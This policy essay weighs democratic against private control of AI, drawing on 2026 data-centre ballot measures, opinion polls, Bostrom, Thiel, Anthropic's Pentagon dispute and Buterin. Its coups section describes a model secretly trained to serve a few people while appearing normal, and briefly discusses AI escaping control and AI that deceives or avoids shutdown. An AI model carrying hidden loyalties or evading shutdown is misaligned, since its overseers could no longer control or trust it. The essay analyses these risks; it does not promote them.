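In 1978 Austrians voted on whether to switch on their first nuclear power station, which had already been built at Zwentendorf on the Danube. Opposition had grown during construction, partly over earthquakes and radioactive waste. Bruno Kreisky, the Socialist chancellor, supported the plant and put the law authorising its operation to a referendum, the first national one since the war. The result was binding, because the law could not take effect if voters rejected it.

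On 5 November 1978, voters rejected the plant by 50.5 per cent to 49.5 per cent, on a turnout of about 64 per cent. The margin was roughly 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million, so about 15,000 people could have reversed the result by changing sides. The 32 per cent of the electorate who voted against the plant stopped a power station that was ready to run.

It is hard to know how many of them were voting about nuclear power. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no even if they liked the plant. He stayed in office and won a bigger majority at the general election six months later. The ballot also offered only yes or no. Some Austrians might have accepted the plant with a firm plan for its waste, just as many American voters accept a data centre with safety rules.

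The decision lasted even though the vote was close. Parliament banned nuclear power that December, and later attempts to revive Zwentendorf failed. After Chernobyl in 1986, opposition to nuclear power became part of the national consensus, and in 1999 Austria made the ban constitutional law. If voters had merely panicked, they would probably have changed their minds once the bills arrived.

But a lasting decision can still be a mistake. The country lost the money it had spent on the plant and burned coal at a new station nearby, and coal smoke kills people every year. Someone who thinks nuclear power is safer than coal can reasonably count the referendum as a failure, even though Zwentendorf could never have an accident. The government also asked far too late, after it had spent so much that a refusal was expensive. AI companies are now committing hundreds of billions of dollars a year before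 any electorate has voted on what they are building.

### The data-centre votes of November 2026

The closest thing so far to a vote on AI took place in American towns and counties on 3 November 2026. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 local measures on data centres. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings before the city approved large industrial projects. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) calls this the largest wave of such votes on record and lists six more from earlier in the year. The results were rarely close. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that 76 per cent of voters supported an outright ban in Urbana, Ohio, and 77 per cent supported one in Hubbard.

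Some reports made the votes sound more drastic than they were. The headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) presents local decisions as state ones, and Bonatesta found only five full bans, along with twelve partial ones. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains that many measures apply only above a certain size, often 25 megawatts of electrical demand, or for a limited time, such as 180 days. The size limits allow ordinary data centres but stop the giant ones that train and run AI. Critics quoted in the article doubt that the 25-megawatt line has a clear technical basis, a weakness Hayek would have expected in rules that fix a number.

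Several places also gave voters a say in later decisions. The New Republic describes a Kansas measure that imposes a ten-year ban on data centres using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, which only another public vote can reverse. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026) records that Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted 66 to 34 per cent to require public approval for certain tax districts costing more than $10 million. The Port Washington rule resembles level 4, because a stated condition now triggers a binding vote whether or not officials want one.

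The votes give little guidance on AI itself, because people were deciding about buildings near their homes. Quinnipiac found that 65 per cent of Americans oppose an AI data centre in their community, and most opponents cited electricity costs and water. Interviewers offered only those two reasons and noise, so the poll can't show how many were also worried about what the computers would do. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens, not officials, started more than half the measures, so opponents had often already organised in the places that voted. A campaign group cited there says that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. If that is right, the result at least shows that heavy advertising did not change many minds.

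Local votes are also more likely to move data centres than to reduce their number. A company refused in Ohio can look elsewhere, and state law may protect projects that already have approval. The National Law Review expects existing data centres to command higher rents because new ones will be harder to build, so some of the industry may profit from the restrictions. A statewide proposal in Ohio failed to qualify for the ballot. California did hold a statewide vote, on a measure to change environmental review for certain projects, but the measure was only loosely related to AI. KALW's *State voters appear to reject ballot measure* (2026) reports that voters seemed to have rejected it and that its sponsor denied it would have let data centres bypass review.

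### Fearful or cautious

Polls don't quite show either pattern we would expect if fear drove people's answers, as Bolt's argument against voting on technology assumes: that people expect little good from AI, and that those who know least are the most hostile. In Annenberg's survey, 57 per cent expected AI to help medical research and 16 per cent expected it to do harm there. For personal privacy, 6 per cent expected help and 69 per cent expected harm. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes a poll in which 57 per cent called AI bad for society, yet half thought it good for them personally. One-third saw a high risk of human extinction, about half as many as saw a high risk to jobs.

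In its survey, the Future of Life Institute tested people's knowledge by asking what AI can already do. Among those who scored highest, 72 per cent rejected building superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49 per cent of those who scored lowest. The test was not neutral, so this gap does not settle whether opposition comes from ignorance. The correct answers included that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so anyone already alarmed by such reports was likely to score well. People who described themselves as experts leaned the other way, with 46 per cent supporting unrestricted development. Experience of using AI made only a modest difference in Annenberg's survey, where 63 per cent of heavy users and 71 per cent of non-users thought the government had done too little.

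Opinions on particular subjects are less steady than the general wish for caution. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. The share of all respondents who thought the government had done too little rose from 65 to 68 per cent, which is within the margin of error, while opposition to local data centres rose from 49 to 61 per cent. The correlation between people's two answers on data centres was 0.55, so their first answers accounted for only about 30 per cent of the variation in their second. Some of the change in people's answers is ordinary noise, and some is probably a response to a summer of bad news about electricity bills.

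Results for smaller groups are even less reliable. The AI Policy Institute found that concern rose with age, from 41 per cent of voters under 35 to 73 per cent of those 65 and over. The Associated Press found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. The two polls used different questions and surveyed different populations, but a politician could cite whichever one showed more concern among the voters they wanted to court.

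The most serious inconsistency concerns China. In Gallup's survey, 79 per cent thought it important for America to have the more advanced AI, and 80 per cent would accept slower development for the sake of safety. Both are possible if China slows down too, or if America's lead is large enough that it can slow down and stay ahead. Otherwise people have to choose, and the Reuters/Ipsos poll suggests most would choose safety, since 73 per cent thought safe and responsible development more important and 23 per cent thought staying ahead more important. But the poll question was easier than the choice a president might face, because it didn't specify how much of the lead America would lose or how much safety it would gain.

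The evidence so far suggests that the public is more cautious than panicked. For three years, in polls sponsored by groups with opposite aims, Americans have said they want AI to develop more slowly, and most prefer safeguards to a ban when offered both. The Cambridge residents, who had months to study a frightening technology, allowed it. Austrians voted against one, but safer terms were not on the ballot. People have not shown that they could set a technical limit or foresee how a particular rule would work.

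## Whether collective or private control is the greater danger to liberty

Most Americans seem to want some rule against building dangerous AI, but such a rule works only if someone can enforce it against people who disagree. The enforcer would have to find and stop hidden laboratories, perhaps in other countries, so it would need more power than any laboratory. Without such a rule, the owners of the best AI might become more powerful than any government that tried to restrain them. Many libertarians and democrats agree that AI is dangerous but disagree about which danger is greater, because libertarians fear an enforcer that nobody could remove, while democrats fear this of the owners.

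### One bad invention

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed blessings, and a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

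He illustrates the danger with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Atomic bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Suppose a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Governments could have closed physics departments and confiscated glass, but students would have worked out how to make a bomb, and a few people would have used one. If one person in a million were willing to destroy a city whatever the punishment, a world of 8 billion would contain 8,000 of them.

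Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no authority can reliably settle conflicts between states over vital interests, and people's motives vary so widely that some would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability.

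| Type | Example | Who causes the disaster | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make at home | A few people who want destruction | Watching everyone closely enough to intervene in time |
| 2a | A nuclear first strike that the attacker would survive | Powerful states with ordinary motives | An authority that can bind states |
| 2b | Global warming several times worse than the real kind | Very many people who each do slight damage | An authority that can make every state do its part |
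| 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Well-meaning people who make a mistake | More caution, if nobody less careful follows |

AI could fit several of these types. Companies that race to launch superintelligence despite a known risk resemble type 2a, and a launch that everyone wrongly believed safe would be type 0. A model that let anyone with a laptop design a plague would be type 1. The differences matter for liberty because type 1 is the main case that calls for surveillance of ordinary people.

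Bostrom imagines a surveillance system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to a computer. AI looks for suspicious behaviour and alerts a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that at about $140 a person each year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's output. Every country would have to take part, because one that refused out of respect for privacy could shelter someone preparing to kill billions.

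The names are satirical, and Bostrom does not recommend building the system. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also warns that despots could use the cameras to prevent rebellion, and that an intolerant majority could use them against unpopular ways of life, much as Masley's imagined town could keep out a mosque. He adds that a world government that adopted a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

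Bostrom's most troubling argument is that a surveillance system would take years to build, while the world might have only days between learning of a black ball and suffering the consequences. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, though he admits that this could make oppression more likely. A system with, say, a 5 per cent chance of preventing a devastation and a 20 per cent chance of serving a lasting tyranny would be worth having only if the devastation would be more than four times as bad as the tyranny. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and people who agreed on them could still disagree about how the two harms compare.

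### Fear as a route to power

The investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, thinks the rescuer is the greater danger. He makes the argument in biblical terms, describing the Antichrist as a tyrant or a system that rules the whole world. In an interview with the Hoover Institution recorded in October 2024, he said that such a ruler would gain power by constantly talking about Armageddon.

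Thiel sees the same plot hole in two old stories about the Antichrist, by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and the English priest Robert Hugh Benson. In both, a charming leader takes over the world, but neither author gives people a believable reason to submit. Thiel thinks nuclear weapons supplied one. After 1945, people could fear the end of the world enough to accept a government they would otherwise reject, and a slogan of the time was "one world or none".

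The argument also works without the theology. Stopping all dangerous AI might require a government to "monitor every keystroke everywhere", as Thiel put it. A government that could do so would have no rival. People can now escape high taxes or a cruel ruler by moving to another country, but they could not leave a world state. Thiel accepts that some technologies are dangerous, but thinks stopping growth would be more dangerous, because people would fight over a fixed amount of wealth and politics would become more autocratic.

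He adds that people should worry more about the Antichrist than about Armageddon because no one is worried about the Antichrist. But a neglected danger can still be the smaller one. A ban on superintelligence would not end economic growth if companies could keep selling and improving weaker systems.

Thiel restated the argument in an essay for the religious magazine First Things. Fortune (2026) objects that his Antichrist, a leader who talks of safety, ethics and global coordination, looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. This resemblance is a reason to be wary of his motives, but an investor can be right about a danger that would also cost him money.

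Thiel's own concession does more damage to his case. His lectures cast the United States as the katechon, the biblical force that holds back the Antichrist. The UnPopulist's *Peter Thiel Looks Everywhere for the Antichrist Except the Mirror* quotes him as admitting that a katechon is not much good unless it is powerful enough to become the Antichrist. He calls America the natural candidate for both. Bostrom, on the other side of the debate, makes a similar point when he writes that if the only aim were to survive a black ball, it would in theory be enough for one superpower to become dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else.

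At the Aspen Ideas Festival in the summer of 2026, Thiel raised a different objection. Pope Leo XIV had called for stronger international regulation of AI, and Thiel said the pope was in effect "working for the Chinese Communists". According to *Peter Thiel in Aspen* (Walters, 2026), he reasoned that Americans might listen to the pope but the Chinese would not, so only the United States would slow down. Thiel therefore objects to limits that bind everyone, because he thinks they lead to tyranny, and to limits that bind only Americans, because he thinks they help China. Someone who accepts both objections can hardly support any serious limit on the pace of AI. Francis Fukuyama, the political scientist who debated him, thought the greatest danger was abandoning the institutions that have sustained democracy. Thiel answered that those institutions now cause paralysis.

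A more modest version of his worry is easier to accept. New Humanist, a British magazine, warns that frightened democracies tend to adopt emergency powers and regret them later. It suggests legislators should debate AI laws in public, limit their scope, and leave them open to challenge and reversal. The European Union's AI Act does fairly well by these tests, but it has no firm sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. Sunset clauses do not always keep powers temporary, however. The US Congress attached them to 16 surveillance powers after the attacks of September 2001, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

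### Rulers who need no followers

Thiel values private power as a counterweight to the state. Bug's *Thiel*, a Croatian account of the Aspen debate, reports that he called the influence of technology companies one of the truly healthy things about America, because it spreads power among several centres. His example was Anthropic, which he expects to win the AI race and which he claimed would rig a presidential election for the Democrats. This example fits his argument poorly, because a company able to rig a presidential election would itself hold concentrated power.

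Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought, that a dictator would have fewer people to persuade if AI could do the work of soldiers and officials. People who seize power have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the country running, and enough refusals can defeat a coup. In August 1991 the Soviet officials who tried to depose Mikhail Gorbachev had tanks in Moscow, but elite units would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

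Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state replaces soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey him personally. This might look like ordinary modernisation until he ignored an election result and nobody could stop him.
- **Secret loyalty.** A few people at a company train a model to behave normally while secretly serving them. The model then passes on this loyalty as it helps to build its successors, and armies and ministries buy the results.
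- **Exclusive access.** A small group keeps the most capable systems for itself. It could have the equivalent of thousands of expert hackers, strategists and weapons designers while its opponents had none.

Nobody has carried out such a coup, and the scenarios depend on AI that is more capable and reliable than today's. They only partly support the case for public control, because either a president or a chief executive could stage one. Moving all the best AI into one government project might make a coup easier, because fewer people would have access to the technology. The report recommends that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that auditors look for secret loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the most powerful systems.

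Progress in AI safety could itself make a coup easier. Many researchers want to build AI that reliably tries to do what its operators intend, because a system with other goals might escape control. They could largely remove that danger by learning how to make AI obey. The danger of misuse would remain for as long as obedient systems existed, since a good operator can become corrupt or hand over to a bad one. If there were a 2 per cent chance each year that an operator would use such a system to seize lasting power, the chance of this happening at least once in 50 years would be

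1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64 per cent.

A law about who may use the system would not solve the problem by itself, because a perfectly obedient AI would help its operator break that law. Developers could instead build systems that refuse unlawful orders from anyone, including their owners. But somebody would have to decide what the systems should refuse, and an AI that resists its operators for good reasons might also resist when it is wrong. People who fear losing control of AI therefore have a reason to want more obedient systems than people who fear dictators do.

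### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, the American government and Anthropic fought over the military's use of Claude, which Anthropic already supplied. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow two uses, the mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Officials said they had no wish to spy on Americans unlawfully, but that a supplier could not dictate military decisions.

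Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which restricts military contractors from doing business with it. In CBS News' *Full interview*, recorded hours later, Amodei called the decision "retaliatory and punitive". He said the company had drawn red lines because crossing them would go against American values.

The Pentagon's best argument is that it answers to an elected president, while nobody elected Amodei to decide what American values require. If aircraft makers could choose which wars their jets flew in, voters would have less control over foreign policy. But a company that declines to sell something does not command anyone. The government could still write its own software or buy from a competitor, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that same night. Anthropic's refusal limited the use of one product, and the government still set military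 policy.

The answer would be different if the government had no other supplier. If only one company had superintelligence, it could decide a war by refusing to supply the government, and voters could not overrule it. The libertarian defence of Anthropic therefore depends on there being competing suppliers.

The government's response is harder to defend, because it could simply have ended the contract. It discouraged other companies from dealing with Anthropic, which put pressure on the company for refusing the government's terms. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while the case continued.

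It is less clear that the refusal protected anyone's liberty. Withholding Claude protects citizens only if officials don't use another system to watch them. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance, but outsiders cannot easily verify this. Amodei had pointed out that officials can legally buy records of Americans' movements without a warrant, and that AI could combine such records into a picture of each person's life. Anthropic was entitled to refuse, but citizens need a law for lasting protection. Congress could close this legal gap for every AI supplier. Anthropic's contract covered only Claude, and a company can change its mind, as Anthropic did about its promise to pause.

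Amodei said in September that a single government could abuse AI "just as easily as a single company could". In CBS News' *Full transcript of "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan," Sept. 13, 2026* (2026), he said he would give up the technology only to "the right combination of governments", and then spoke of oversight instead of a handover.

Governments and companies are dangerous in different ways. A government already has police and an army, so it needs less help from AI to become a tyranny. But voters and courts can restrain a democratic government, while a company's customers and shareholders are a much weaker check on what it does to outsiders. A group of democracies might be safer than either, since its members could watch one another. It would be very different from Thiel's world state as long as each member could leave and kept its own army. But it would not include China, and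 Amodei told CBS News that a speed limit agreed with China would need "ironclad" checks against cheating. He did not know whether that was possible.

### Defence and divided power

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would reduce both dangers by changing which technologies people develop first. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he calls for faster progress on technology that favours defence over attack and does not rely on a central authority. His examples include air filters and vaccines against pandemics, software that is harder to hack, and tools that help people judge what is true online. Buterin thinks free societies do better where defence is easy, and gives mountainous Switzerland as an example. People who are well protected against viruses have less reason to let the state watch everyone who might make one.

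Bostrom had already recommended slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He also described some narrow precautions that fall far short of watching everyone. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so nobody else would need a DNA-making machine. But he doubted that such measures could protect the world if destruction kept its advantage over defence for long. Air filters work against many viruses at once, but nobody yet knows what would protect people from a hostile superintelligence.

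In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin suggested that if making people liable for harm proved insufficient, governments could prepare a way to pause AI worldwide. Large AI computers would contain a chip that let them run only if three international bodies all signed an electronic permit every week. Each permit would cover every machine or none, so the bodies could not shut down one company while sparing its rival. In an emergency, he thought, a pause might cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

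The three bodies could stop everyone but could not order anyone to act, so their power would be much less useful to a tyrant than cameras or police. Each body could still halt a whole industry, which is a great deal of power. A country that made its own chips could leave out the control, so inspectors would have to look for such chips.

Constitutional rules could divide power in a similar way. An agency with the power to halt a model's training does not need access to the model. Courts could review its orders, and its powers could expire unless legislators renewed them. Governments could also buy AI from several suppliers and make sure no single official commanded all of it. Companies could face matching limits, such as outside audits and a requirement to record any use of the strongest systems by executives. These measures would slow an honest official or executive in an emergency. They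 would also work only while the people in power still obeyed the courts, so a country would need to adopt them early.

### Whether the usual arguments survive

In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that markets and democracy will remain the best institutions even after transformative AI arrives. They examine whether AI, space settlement or extreme economic growth would undermine the assumptions behind the standard arguments for each institution. They compare today's pessimists with Marx, who saw real problems in early industry but did not foresee how liberal societies would adapt. Wages rose, voters created welfare states, and governments broke up monopolies.

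Goldstein and Salib think the case for markets holds up well even against a superintelligent planner. Such a planner could process far more data than the Soviet Union could, but some of the information it needed would not exist until people made choices at real prices. And where a market works properly, even a perfect planner could not make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Their argument therefore depends on how often markets fail. They expect AI to make bargaining cheaper and externalities easier to measure. They add that harmful externalities, such as car crashes, are almost always local. But the one that worries people most, an uncontrolled superintelligence, would be an exception.

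Technology could weaken some of their arguments for democracy and strengthen others. Pooling many opinions may become less valuable if technology makes individual predictions very accurate. Being able to remove bad rulers becomes more valuable, because dictators who lived much longer could do much more harm. Compromise also becomes more valuable if humans have to share the world with AI systems that have different goals.

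Goldstein and Salib also expect democracies to keep providing public services, because leaders who need many supporters cannot afford to bribe them all. Suppose a leader can spend $1 billion on gifts to his supporters or on a health service worth $300 to each citizen. If 1,000 generals and officials keep him in power, he can give each $1 million. If he needs 5 million voters, he can give each only $200, so the health service will win him more support. This reasoning also holds in a rich future, but only while leaders still need voters.

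Elections have also protected poor people by making promises to them believable. During an uprising, the rich might offer to pay higher taxes and then change their minds once it ended. Giving poor people the vote makes the offer much harder to withdraw. Goldstein and Salib admit that elites would have no special reason to share their wealth if AI removed any risk of revolution. They reply that new weapons might make citizens more dangerous to the state, as Bostrom's hypothesis implies, and that AI systems with their own goals might make demands on leaders. But more dangerous citizens would give the state a strong reason to build a surveillance system like the one Bostrom describes, and obedient AI systems would not make demands of their own.

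Some researchers fear that a state that no longer needed its citizens' labour would ignore them, as some oil states do. Goldstein and Salib answer that oil states usually own the oil, whereas a state that taxed privately owned AI would still depend on the owners. They argue that if a single company owned all the AI, voters could tax it heavily or seize it. But this assumes that the company could not resist. Standard Oil could not use its oil to defend itself when the American government broke it up in 1911, but an AI company might be able to use its AI to do so.

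Goldstein and Salib also point out that no institution has ever had the unchallenged military and economic dominance needed to impose its values permanently, and that elections, separate branches of government and individual rights help to prevent it. That record is less reassuring if coups mostly failed because too few people were willing to help. Goldstein and Salib make a good case for wanting markets and democracy after AI transforms the economy, but they do not show that these institutions would survive an attempt to seize power during that transformation.

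Goldstein and Salib accept that liberal institutions would need major changes. If every AI system could vote, for example, whoever bought the most computers could create the most voters. They suggest denying the vote to systems that merely serve a human who can already vote, or limiting AI systems' total share of the vote.

### What evidence would help to decide

How much collective control threatens liberty depends heavily on how much computing power a dangerous system requires. Training the most capable models now takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Inspectors could count the chips, measure the electricity and check how the sites use both, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium. They would learn some commercial secrets but would not need to know what anyone typed at home.

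This approach may not work forever. Suppose it costs $1 billion to train a dangerous system today, and better methods cut that cost by two-thirds every year. After about ten and a half years, someone could do it for $10,000. If the cost fell by 90% each year, this would take five years. Governments would then have to choose between accepting the danger and watching individuals. They could face that choice much sooner if someone stole or published a dangerous model, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

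Governments could test the inspectors by hiding practice training runs for them to find. If inspectors found nearly all the runs without reading users' files, Thiel would have less reason to say that control requires monitoring every keystroke. If small groups began training dangerous systems on ordinary computers, he would have more reason to fear the enforcers, but leaving everyone free to build would also be more dangerous.

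How the enforcers behave also matters. Libertarians would have less to fear from an agency that gave up its emergency powers on time and obeyed court rulings against it, and more to fear from one that used inspections to punish critics. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic already gives some support to their fears.

Supporters of democratic control should watch how far the leading company is ahead of its rivals. If several companies in different countries remain within a few months of one another, none of them can easily dictate to a government. If one company's lead grows to several years because its AI does most of its research, leaving that company to govern itself becomes much more dangerous.

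Researchers could also plant secret loyalties in test models and see whether auditors find them. If auditors usually did, it would be safer for either companies or governments to own powerful AI. If not, armies and ministries would have good reason not to rely on such systems, whoever had built them.
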